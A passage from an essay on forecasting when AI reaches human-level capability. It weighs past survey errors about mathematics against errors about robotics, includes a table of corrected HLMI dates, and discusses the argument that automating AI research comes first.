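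Their comparison helps explain why the old dates failed, but it doesn't provide a new one, and a ladder with an unknown number of rungs could end soon. The point about exams is also weaker in mathematics, where AI now does part of the job by proving new theorems, though it still applies to most other professions. Marcus raised a similar doubt about the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he thought Claude could not have found without Alpöge's guidance.

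The AI Futures Project answers the objection about jobs by arguing that AI has to master only one, AI research, because automated researchers would then quickly develop whatever the other jobs require. The surveys of AI researchers support this a little. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating surgeons, shop staff and truck drivers, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers. Whether the argument holds depends on how much of the remaining difficulty lies in research and how much in experiments, hardware and data from the physical world, which better researchers cannot produce by thought alone.

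The errors of optimism about robots are the most direct objection to offsetting. They come from the same recent period as the errors about mathematics, and in the 2016 survey they come from the same group of researchers. One could try to correct the survey's HLMI forecast by multiplying its 45-year wait by the ratio of actual to forecast wait for some other milestone, but the answer depends almost entirely on the milestone one chooses:

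| Basis for the correction | Ratio | Corrected date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 0.27 | 2028 |
| All 32 milestones, with no clear overall bias | About 1 | 2061 |
| Folding laundry | At least 1.9 | 2102 or later |

None of these dates is a serious forecast, but HLMI requires every task, including both proving theorems and folding laundry, so the slowest tasks should matter most. Researchers surveyed in 2023 already put installing the electrical wiring in a house among the most distant tasks on their list. Their errors about robots are therefore a good reason to doubt that HLMI will come much sooner than they said, unless AI itself speeds up robotics.

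The objection is much weaker against the other recent dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and the AI Futures Project's dates concern AI research and white-collar jobs. For those forecasts, mathematics and programming are closer comparisons than laundry, so forecasters' underestimates of progress in those two fields are a better reason to take early dates seriously.
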